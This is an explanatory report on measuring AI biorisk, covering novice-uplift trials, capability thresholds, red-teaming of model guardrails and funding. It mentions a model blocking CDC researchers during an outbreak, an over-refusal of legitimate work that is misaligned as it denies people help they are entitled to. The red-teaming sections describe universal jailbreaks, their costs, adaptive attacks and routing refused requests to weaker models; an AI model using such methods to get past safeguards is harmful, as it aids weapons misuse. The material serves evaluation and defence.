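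Benchmarks were most useful when models did badly on them. A model that scored lower than a biologist was unlikely to be able to guide a novice through difficult work, so its developer could largely rule out the danger. Developers can no longer use most biology benchmarks this way, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous either. Experts write the questions in technical language, so the test measures how well the model answers a user who knows what to ask. A novice may ask the wrong question or fail to notice when an answer is wrong.

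### Tasks on a computer

To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have AI with people who don't. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did this with 57 novices. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from mid-2025. Both groups worked on eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

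Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, a figure that Chan and colleagues repeat, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure:

Odds without AI: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053

Odds with AI: 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22

Accuracy with AI: 0.22 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 18%

Accuracy therefore rose to about three and a half times its level without AI. The gap between the odds ratio and the rise in accuracy grows as tasks get easier. If half the answers had been right without AI, the same odds ratio would have meant 81% accuracy with AI, only 1.6 times as high.

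Experts had taken four of the eight benchmarks without AI, and the novices with AI outscored them on three of those four. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison favors the novices.

The models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices with AI scored 42.2%. The novices evidently failed to get good answers from the models, or rejected the good answers they got.

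AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the internet-only group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. The researchers had given everyone the main published paper on the subject, and they suspect this removed the part of the work where AI would have helped most. If so, much of the uplift in the other tasks may have come from AI helping people find and combine information. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result on this task less certain.

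The study was also small, with ten people doing the written and multiple-choice tasks. Some participants had experience testing language models, which most novices lack.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect when it asked non-experts to write plans for laboratory work. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). The Institute also tested some AI-written plans in a laboratory to check that its scoring was realistic. But someone with a good plan may still be unable to carry it out.

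### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could do the work itself. Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off.

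The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They received safety training and a short course on using chat models, but no instruction in biology. They had to find suitable methods and choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks used low-risk materials and required some of the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

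Before the trial began, the researchers had chosen their main measure, which was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Core: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
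| Measuring an RNA sample | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Other results also suggested modest help. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the internet group. That difference was statistically significant, but the researchers did not adjust for the many comparisons they made.

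### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main result depends heavily on a few individuals:

Observed ratio: (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

With two more successes in the AI group and one fewer in the other: (6 ÷ 77) ÷ (4 ÷ 76) ≈ 1.48

If the results had been different for three people, an apparent disadvantage of about 20% would have become an apparent uplift of almost 50%. The 95% interval around the observed ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

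With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or about 2.6 times the internet group's success rate, for the trial's own statistical test to show a significant difference. If ten people with AI had succeeded, roughly twice the internet group's rate, the researchers would still have had to report no significant difference.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Once it was clear how hard the tasks were, the team calculated that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence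 against the very large uplift that many people expected, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in people's ability. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 times as likely. These estimates draw on many more successes than the main result does. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so the next trial should test the 1.4 figure before anyone relies on it.

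### From test results to capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes a kind of user and a kind of weapon. Each test covers only part of what that user would have to do, so developers have to combine several incomplete results. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions. According to the Hindustan Times, the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Under this approach, a developer applies the stronger guardrails unless it can show that a model falls short of the threshold.

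Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 if it can help make new and potentially far more destructive ones. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI's "High" level is close to CB-1, because it covers models that can meaningfully help novices create known threats.

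Small trials have influenced decisions about guardrails. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in its own trials on acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to stricter guardrails for Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants.

Each company judges whether its own model has reached a threshold, so reaching one doesn't mean that anyone has measured a particular amount of uplift. The laboratory trial does not show that the companies were wrong to act, since it could easily have missed a moderate effect. There is also no agreed amount of uplift that should trigger stronger guardrails. If one company acted at an uplift of 1.4 times and another waited for 3 times, they could reach opposite decisions from the same trial.

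The evidence for CB-2 decisions is probably even weaker. METR explains that a trial of expert teams would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when the work is new. The research itself could also be dangerous. A finding that a model has not reached CB-2 therefore has to rely more on expert opinion and indirect tests.

### Is hands-on skill still the main barrier?

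People who think the present risk is small often point to tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by practice and rarely write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to transfer a small amount of liquid properly. The trial's participants seem to have missed having someone to watch, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

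A real attacker would also face obstacles that the trial left out. The participants had an equipped laboratory and materials, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a long series of steps makes success very unlikely even if AI helps with some of them. If each of seven steps had a 50% chance of success, all seven would succeed less than 1% of the time.

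That arithmetic is correct, but small improvements multiply too. If AI raised the chance of success at each step from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8% to 2.8%, which is still low but about three and a half times as high.

As with layered guardrails, the calculation also assumes the steps are independent. In the trial's internet-only group, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus, a step they could attempt only after growing cells successfully. If those successes had been independent, about 2% of the group would have completed all three core tasks. Instead, 6.6% did, probably because the same capable people kept succeeding. That was only five people, but the result is a reason to look at the most capable novices as well as the average one.

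Others argue that the trial tested models that are already out of date. Transcripts of the participants' conversations partly support this argument. SecureBio and RAND found wrong advice in them, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". A better model can make fewer such mistakes, although it cannot give a novice manual skill.

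Users may also improve. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs can help a model identify what went wrong. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a skill traditionally learned from a mentor. The UK AI Security Institute says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells. The Institute has published too little about its studies to explain the difference.

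Some experts who test chatbots for AI companies are alarmed by what they have seen. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said one chatbot answered questions he had not thought to ask, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). If models do this reliably, it would weaken the argument that novices are held back by not knowing what to ask. But a novice, unlike Relman, might not be able to judge the answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

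A model can give uplift even with public information, if people would otherwise fail to find it. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio makes this point by contrasting a complete answer to one question with a long and probably unsuccessful search. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, stresses in the same article that few people want to commit terrorism and that those who do seldom have the necessary expertise. AI could matter because it gives expertise to the few people who have the motive, but there may be so few of them that the yearly risk stays low.

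The claim that newer models have made the trial's results outdated is plausible but unproven. Benchmark scores have risen since mid-2025, but they were already high when the trial began. OpenAI's o3, one of the models that participants used, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. Participants who used the models still had no measurable advantage in completing the core tasks, so higher scores alone do not show that today's models would provide one. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published.

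There is even less evidence about other users and systems. Chan and colleagues note that uplift may depend on how much a person already knows, and a trial of novices cannot measure how much AI helps a trained biologist. AI agents raise a separate question because they can do some of the work themselves. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an agent has started a biological-weapons project on its own, but treats the possibility as a serious future risk.

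### What a better answer would cost

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to METR. That falls between METR's figures for two benchmarks, an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but benchmarks often become too easy within months. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial needed the full attention of four people for more than a year.

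The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. The Forum's members have an interest in the result, and the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main measure in advance and published their analysis code, so outsiders can check much of the work.

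A trial that could detect moderate uplift would have to be much larger. By the standard formula, researchers would need roughly 315 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. At the same average cost per person, the trial would cost almost $8 million. The real figure should be lower, because the researchers would not have to design every task again. They could also give people more time or simpler tasks. More people would then succeed, so a smaller trial could detect a difference.

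Trials are hard to speed up, even with more money. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, and companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between. It also advises companies to develop guardrails before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because recent classifiers probably took months to build.

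If a trial ends after a hosted model is released, the developer can still use the results to strengthen the model's guardrails. The developer of an open-weight model would need the results before release.

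## Testing whether the guardrails hold

To test guardrails, researchers leave them on and measure how much work it takes to get a model to help an attacker. They usually switch the guardrails off when measuring uplift, which is how much the model could help.

### From a stated harm to a retest

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends that developers first state what their guardrails have to prevent and which attackers they have to stop. Without that statement, test results are hard to interpret, because a guardrail that stops a casual user might fail within a week against a well-funded group. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test in which the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

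Experts on the threat then write requests that cover what such a person would need to ask. The requests are themselves sensitive, so testers generally keep them private. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, used 360 questions, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Two outside specialists rated each question in the more technical half to check that it made scientific sense and had little legitimate use. Without the check for legitimate use, a model would fail the test for giving a real scientist a proper answer. Testers who cannot handle such questions safely can use harmless stand-ins, as the filtering researchers did with medicine, but a guardrail may work less well on a dangerous subject than on a harmless one.

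The testers next receive a budget of time and a defined level of access. Clymer and colleagues argue that they should have at least the resources of the assumed attacker, know how the guardrails work, and earn large sums for getting through. The developer records how many requests each tester gets answered over time, which shows how much effort each further answer takes. Account bans would interrupt this, so the testers keep their accounts and the developer adds time to their score for each ban they would have received. A separate team works out how much time to add.

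Grading answers is hard because one can open with a refusal and still contain dangerous detail, or sound willing and contain nothing useful. Clymer and colleagues propose scoring each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the model without guardrails. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, too many for people to read, so it used three automated graders and had its own red teamers label 600 answers as a check. The automated graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the test probably undercounts weaknesses.

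Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer, which repairs the guardrails and has them tested again. FAR.AI sent the companies its full report before it published a version without the operational details. The retest should include new attacks, because a developer can block the exact attack in the report and leave the underlying weakness in place. The Institute also recommends reassessing the guardrails regularly after release, since new jailbreaks keep appearing.

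### Who does the testing

| Testers | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company red team | Deepest, including unreleased models and individual guardrails | Low, because the company employs the testers and decides what to publish | Staff and outside specialists |
| Bug bounty | Whatever the company offers participants | Mixed, because outsiders do the testing but the company sets the rules | Mostly rewards for success |
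| Government testers | Often early and detailed, by agreement with the company | No commercial interest, but they need the company's cooperation | Permanent expert staff, paid by taxpayers |
| Independent groups | Usually the same service that customers buy | High, because they choose and name their own targets | Little for computing, more for specialists |

Company red teams can find weaknesses in time for the company to delay a release. OpenAI, for example, has used biology experts to test its guardrails under realistic conditions. But a company that wants to launch a model benefits if its guardrails pass. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose keeping the company's shareholders off the red team.

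A bug bounty pays outsiders for each weakness they report. If nobody claims the reward, the guardrail may be strong, or the reward may be too small to interest skilled people. Experts working outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for one version of its classifiers, which is a reason not to rely on a bounty alone. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers also watch the black market for jailbreaks and buy any whose price falls to what a novice might pay.

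The UK AI Security Institute has about 100 employees and was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could presumably end them.

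Independent groups don't need such an agreement, and their computing costs can be low. Judging by FAR.AI's published averages, its random search for jailbreaks cost about $3,700 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting staff time. But independent groups usually can't test a model until the public can use it.

### A universal jailbreak in every system

By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose guardrails it had tested. The answers it obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without guardrails. This weakens the hope, raised by Anthropic's experiments, that getting past a classifier will make the model's advice worse. Timm and colleagues cite later research in which this loss of quality disappeared as models became more capable.

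Some models' guardrails have become much harder to get past. The Institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's guardrails and more than 7 hours to get past the later one's, roughly a 40-fold increase.

That is real progress, but the comparison has limits. Testers spent the 10 minutes finding and applying an attack that was already public, while the 7 hours included inventing a new one, so part of the difference may come from fixing a single well-known weakness. The comparison also covers only two models, which the Institute does not name. Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team, calls expert time a "pretty rough metric" (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture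 yet* adds that these controlled tests do not measure real-world risk.

The Institute credits the improvement to the companies' work on guardrails. In a public competition, models' general capability was only weakly related to how well they resisted attempts to trick them, accounting for about 10% of the variation (R² = 0.097). The competition covered many kinds of harm, so the figure might be different for biology alone.

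Davies's other comparisons support the same conclusion. His team took about five hours to get past one model's guardrails against biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to get past those against other kinds of harm. The model was equally capable in both cases, so the most likely explanation is that its developer had concentrated on preventing biological misuse. The time needed also varied among recent models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

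Seven hours is only a working day for an expert. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but a novice might use one that somebody else had shared. Expert time may also become a poorer measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Institute argues for strong guardrails on the grounds that they can delay misuse while governments and others strengthen their defences.

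### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison of flagship models from four companies, all tested in the previous few weeks. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random from known techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the questions in any of the five domains.

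| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |

For Grok and Gemini, the cost is FAR.AI's spending on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. The figure applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so it is better for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would cost. Skill also makes a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's choices were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

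The low prices do not apply to biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak in any of the four models. The expert's choices produced none in Grok 4.5 either, although they had produced ten in the older Grok 4.3. When the researchers asked the biology questions without a jailbreak, each company's system blocked at least 80% of them before the model could answer. In the other domains, Gemini's system blocked almost nothing at that stage. This contrast fits BioTIER's evidence that Google had placed a separate biology guardrail around the model.

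However, the biology result is less certain than it looks, because the automated graders missed a third of the real successes in biology. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, a jailbreak that worked on every biology question would score only about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The graders did find the ten universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.3, but they may have missed others.

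Comparisons between domains also depend on how FAR.AI calculates the cost. By the simple average, cyber was Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find and confirm one universal jailbreak, after adjusting for near-duplicates. By that measure, cyber was the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains to jailbreak, at $206, and chemical weapons was the cheapest, at $102. The models ranked in the same order under both measures.

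FAR.AI used the test to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must resist this set of easily available attacks, using the kinds of defence that other companies already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. It also warns that a model may pass and still not be secure.

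The standard would be a useful minimum, but the published test does not count false positives. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, when such a mistake could do serious harm. A government that adopted the standard should also limit false positives, perhaps measuring them with harmless questions like BioTIER's.

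### Why "none found" fits with the Institute's result

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them against every question would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The Institute's experts, by contrast, can spend hours on one system and change their approach as they learn. In Franco's (2026) automated test of Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, nearly all fixed attacks failed, but adaptive ones sometimes succeeded.

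Even for fixed attacks, finding none in 1,000 attempts does not mean that none exist. Suppose that 0.3% of all the possible combinations were universal jailbreaks. The chance of missing them all in 1,000 random attempts would be:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The result is therefore good evidence that the true share is below about 0.3%. But FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of those is more than 300,000. The estimate of more than $14,000 rests on the same reasoning. It is a lower limit on what someone would probably spend searching at random, which a skilled attacker would not do.

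OpenAI and Anthropic had also recently fixed weaknesses in the two models that passed FAR.AI's test, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks, though the Institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cyber jailbreak, and that Anthropic restored access on 1 July after addressing it. FAR.AI tested both models in the week of 13 July, so its "none found" result may partly reflect fixes the companies made after earlier testing.

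Other tests give different numbers because they measure different things. Cisco tested 15 models with questions about biological weapons and reported attack success rates from 8% to 88%, according to The Next Web. These rates are the share of attempts that worked. Even the model at 88% might have no universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's definition, which requires a single method to work across a whole subject.

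### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether guardrails that take seven hours of expert effort to break are protection enough. It can use a safety case to help decide. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues outline one that uses red-team results to estimate how much harm the model would add.

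They compare the world without the model, with an unguarded version of it and with the guarded version. In each, the expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × P

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the harm from a successful attempt, and *P* is the average chance of success. *P* depends on how long attackers are willing to work and how far that work gets them:

P = ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The function *f(t)* describes how many attackers would work for a time *t*, and *p(t)* is their chance of success after that much work. The red team's results change *p(t)*. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day to an unguarded model, *r* requests take *r/Q* days. With guardrails, the same progress takes *r/Q + E(r)* days, where *E(r)* is the time spent getting past them. The risk added by the guarded model is *R* with the model minus *R* without it.

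Suppose that novices make 20 attempts a year, that anyone who finishes the work has a 1% chance of success, and that a success kills 10,000 people. With the unguarded model the work takes 100 days and 200 requests. If getting past the guardrails takes half a day per request, it takes 200 days. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

| Situation | Days of work needed | Attackers willing to work that long | Expected deaths per year | Added by the model |
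|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 300 | 5% | 100 | – |
| Unguarded model | 100 | 40% | 800 | 700 |
| Guarded model | 200 | 10% | 200 | 100 |

If the company had set a limit of 200 added deaths a year, it could release the guarded model but not the unguarded one. The guardrails in this example reduce the risk because most people give up, but they never make an attack impossible.

A universal jailbreak that everyone could use would remove the delay, and the added deaths would eventually rise from 100 to 700. The rise would take time because attackers would still need to do the work. In a simulation with example numbers, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk took three months to pass the limit after such a jailbreak appeared. A developer that kept testing and could repair its guardrails or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month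 figure as arbitrary, and it would be too slow for any harm that an attacker could cause within days. The plan also works only for a hosted model.

### Where the safety case can fail

The estimates about attackers are the least certain. Nobody has good data on how many people would try or how long they would persist, so these estimates come from expert judgement. If novices made 60 attempts a year instead of 20, the guarded model in the example would add 300 deaths and fail, even with the same guardrails. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". A developer can choose cautious values, but overly cautious ones may lead it to restrict a useful model unnecessarily.

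Some attackers will not be novices. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which people used or tried to use Claude for work that could support biological weapons, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. One involved a military research institute, and another a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Some of the work also had legitimate scientific uses. A safety case based on a lone person with $30,000 would not cover a state laboratory, and red teamers who easily outperform a novice may not outperform the laboratory's staff.

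In the military case, an intermediary service also sent requests to more permissive models after Claude had refused them. Clymer and colleagues measure the risk that one model adds to existing risk. If a rival's poorly guarded model already gives attackers the same help, a new model adds little risk, even if its own guardrails are weak. Several companies could each produce a sound safety case on this basis while the total risk remained high.

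Another weak point is the set of test requests, because the developer has to assume that attackers will ask for roughly the same things as the red team did. The Institute has found uneven protection even within one category of misuse, with models answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A test that left out those requests would make the guardrails look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues suggest including requests that should be especially easy to get answered, so that blocking them is stronger evidence that the guardrails would also block the requests left out. This is harder when there are many different routes to the same harm.

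Test results also go out of date. BioTIER recorded large changes in some models' refusals within weeks. A new version can improve in one area and get worse in another. Grok 4.5 no longer had Grok 4.3's known biology weaknesses, but random search found more universal jailbreaks in it overall. If a developer trains its guardrails on the red team's own attempts, the next test can be misleading, because the guardrails may have learned to stop little beyond those testers' attacks. Clymer and colleagues would allow such training only as part of the routine repairs that continue after release.

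Secrecy makes all these problems harder for outsiders to spot. Testers have good reason to withhold working jailbreaks and dangerous questions, but readers can't judge whether the questions were representative without seeing them. FAR.AI offers its full report on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. The Institute recommends that companies show their reasoning to outside reviewers and consider publishing a redacted version. That version could describe what kind of attacker the company assumed, how many hours its testers spent, when the test took place and any later changes to the guardrails, without revealing working attacks.

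## Who pays for the work now

Governments, AI companies and charities all pay for work on AI and biological weapons, but their spending is hard to add up. Some announcements give a single figure for several years, some count computing credits as money, and several list general biodefence under AI security. The table lists the main publicly disclosed sums.

| Funder and recipient | Amount | Date and period | Form | What it pays for |
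|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, for the AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Announced October 2026, no period given | Cash | General biodefence at first |
| OpenAI, for the Lab | £100m | Announced October 2026, no period given | In kind | General biodefence at first |
| Anthropic, for the Lab | Up to £100m | Announced October 2026, no period given | In kind | General biodefence at first |
| UK government, for the rest of its AI biosecurity initiative | £65m | Announced October 2026, no period given | Cash | General biodefence |
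| UK government, existing plan for the AI Security Institute | £240m | April 2026 to March 2030 | Cash | Testing and research on many AI risks |
| UK government, increase for the Institute | £120m | Announced October 2026, no period given | Cash | Testing and research on many AI risks |
| US Congress, for the federal AI testing centre | Up to $10m | Fiscal year 2026 | Cash | Testing and standards for many AI risks |
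| US bill H.R. 9363, for the same centre | $20m a year | Fiscal years 2027 to 2032 | Cash, if Congress passes the bill and then provides the money | Testing and standards for many AI risks |
| US State Department | $4m | One call for proposals | Cash | Guardrails on chemical and biological AI models |
| European Commission | About €9m | Tender issued in 2025 | Cash | Testing, with biology as one of several subjects |
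| AI companies and philanthropists, through the AI Safety Fund | Over $10m | Launched October 2023 | Cash | Testing and research on guardrails |
| Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation | $1.9m | 2025 laboratory trial | Cash | Testing |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25bn | Pledged October 2025, no deadline | Pledge | Health and "AI resilience", with no published split |

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

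The UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to protect against biological threats, on 24 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) calls it the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation and puts its backing at up to £300 million. The government is providing £100 million of this. The other £200 million is in-kind contributions, meaning non-cash support such as computing credits, model access or staff time.

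The Lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. Despite the Lab's name, these are general biodefence rather than guardrails on AI models. Its wider mission includes preventing threats, so it could work on guardrails later. It will also help the UK medicines regulator prepare to regulate drugs designed by AI.

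The Lab is part of a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the remaining £65 million will strengthen biological surveillance and pay for countermeasures against priority pathogens. So for now the whole initiative is general biodefence. It adds to the £1 billion the government announced in 2025 for a *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*, which covers natural and accidental outbreaks as well as deliberate attacks.

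Headline totals can obscure what the money is for. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, counts over £415 million for "AI security" in the government's autumn package. That total includes the £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £130 million for two cyber-defence projects. None of these four items is reserved for guardrails against biological misuse.

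A smaller fund might pay for some of this work. The same package included £60 million for a scheme through which the government buys new technology from British companies. HM Treasury lists AI security and assurance among the scheme's purposes, but it also covers health and care, so the share for guardrails could be small.

### What the companies' credits are worth

OpenAI will give the Lab £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. HM Treasury describes the combined £200 million as "AI model credits", although some of Anthropic's share will be staff time.

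A credit usually costs the company less than its face value, because the price of using a model includes a margin above the cost of running it. Credits that nobody uses cost the company almost nothing. Suppose that running a model costs 40% of the listed price and that the Lab uses 70% of its credits. (These numbers are only for illustration, and treat the whole £200 million as credits at list price.)

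Value of the credits used, at list price: £200m × 0.7 = £140m

Cost to the companies: £140m × 0.4 = £56m

The Lab might still get £140 million of benefit if it would otherwise have paid full price for the same use. If it would have bought much less, the benefit is smaller. It is therefore misleading to add £200 million of credits to £100 million of cash as though they were the same thing.

Credits also can't pay salaries or equip a laboratory. A model can quickly generate thousands of possible vaccines, but scientists have to make and test the promising ones. The Lab's £100 million of cash has to cover most of that work unless other donors or partners share the cost. The government intends the Lab to attract philanthropic money as well.

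The Lab could presumably have applied for some of OpenAI's help without the new commitment. The help will come through Rosalind Biodefense, which already offered non-profits in any country free use of GPT-Rosalind. However, the new commitment also covers computing and other models.

Two other companies have not put a value on their contributions. Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will provide models and expertise. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "will look to" provide access to its models, which is a weaker commitment than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Omitting these contributions understates the total, but counting credits at full price probably overstates it.

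### The AI Security Institute's budget

The AI Security Institute does more to test guardrails than the Lab probably will at first. DSIT (2025), the UK's science and technology department, planned to give the Institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. DSIT said this would maintain the Institute's current operations, though the drop to £60 million is a cut of about 9% in cash terms.

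In October 2026 the Treasury promised another £120 million, and the Budget confirmed it, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The Treasury's announcement gives no period for the increase. If all of it falls within the existing four-year plan, the average budget would be:

(£240m + £120m) ÷ 4 = £90m a year

That is about 36% more than in 2025/26. The Treasury made the announcement more than halfway through 2026/27, so most of the money may go to the remaining three years. The budget would then be about £100 million a year from April 2027. If the £120 million has to last longer, the increase would be smaller.

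Only part of the Institute's budget will go to biology, because the Institute also tests models for other dangers, such as cyber attacks, and researches how to make AI systems safer. Some of that research, such as its data-filtering study with EleutherAI, concerns guardrails. DSIT does not divide the budget by type of risk.

Reid (2026) calls the Institute the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating leading AI models, and the American figures support that description. The headline of this Bloomberg report, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, gives the amount in euros, but it is in pounds.

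### The United States

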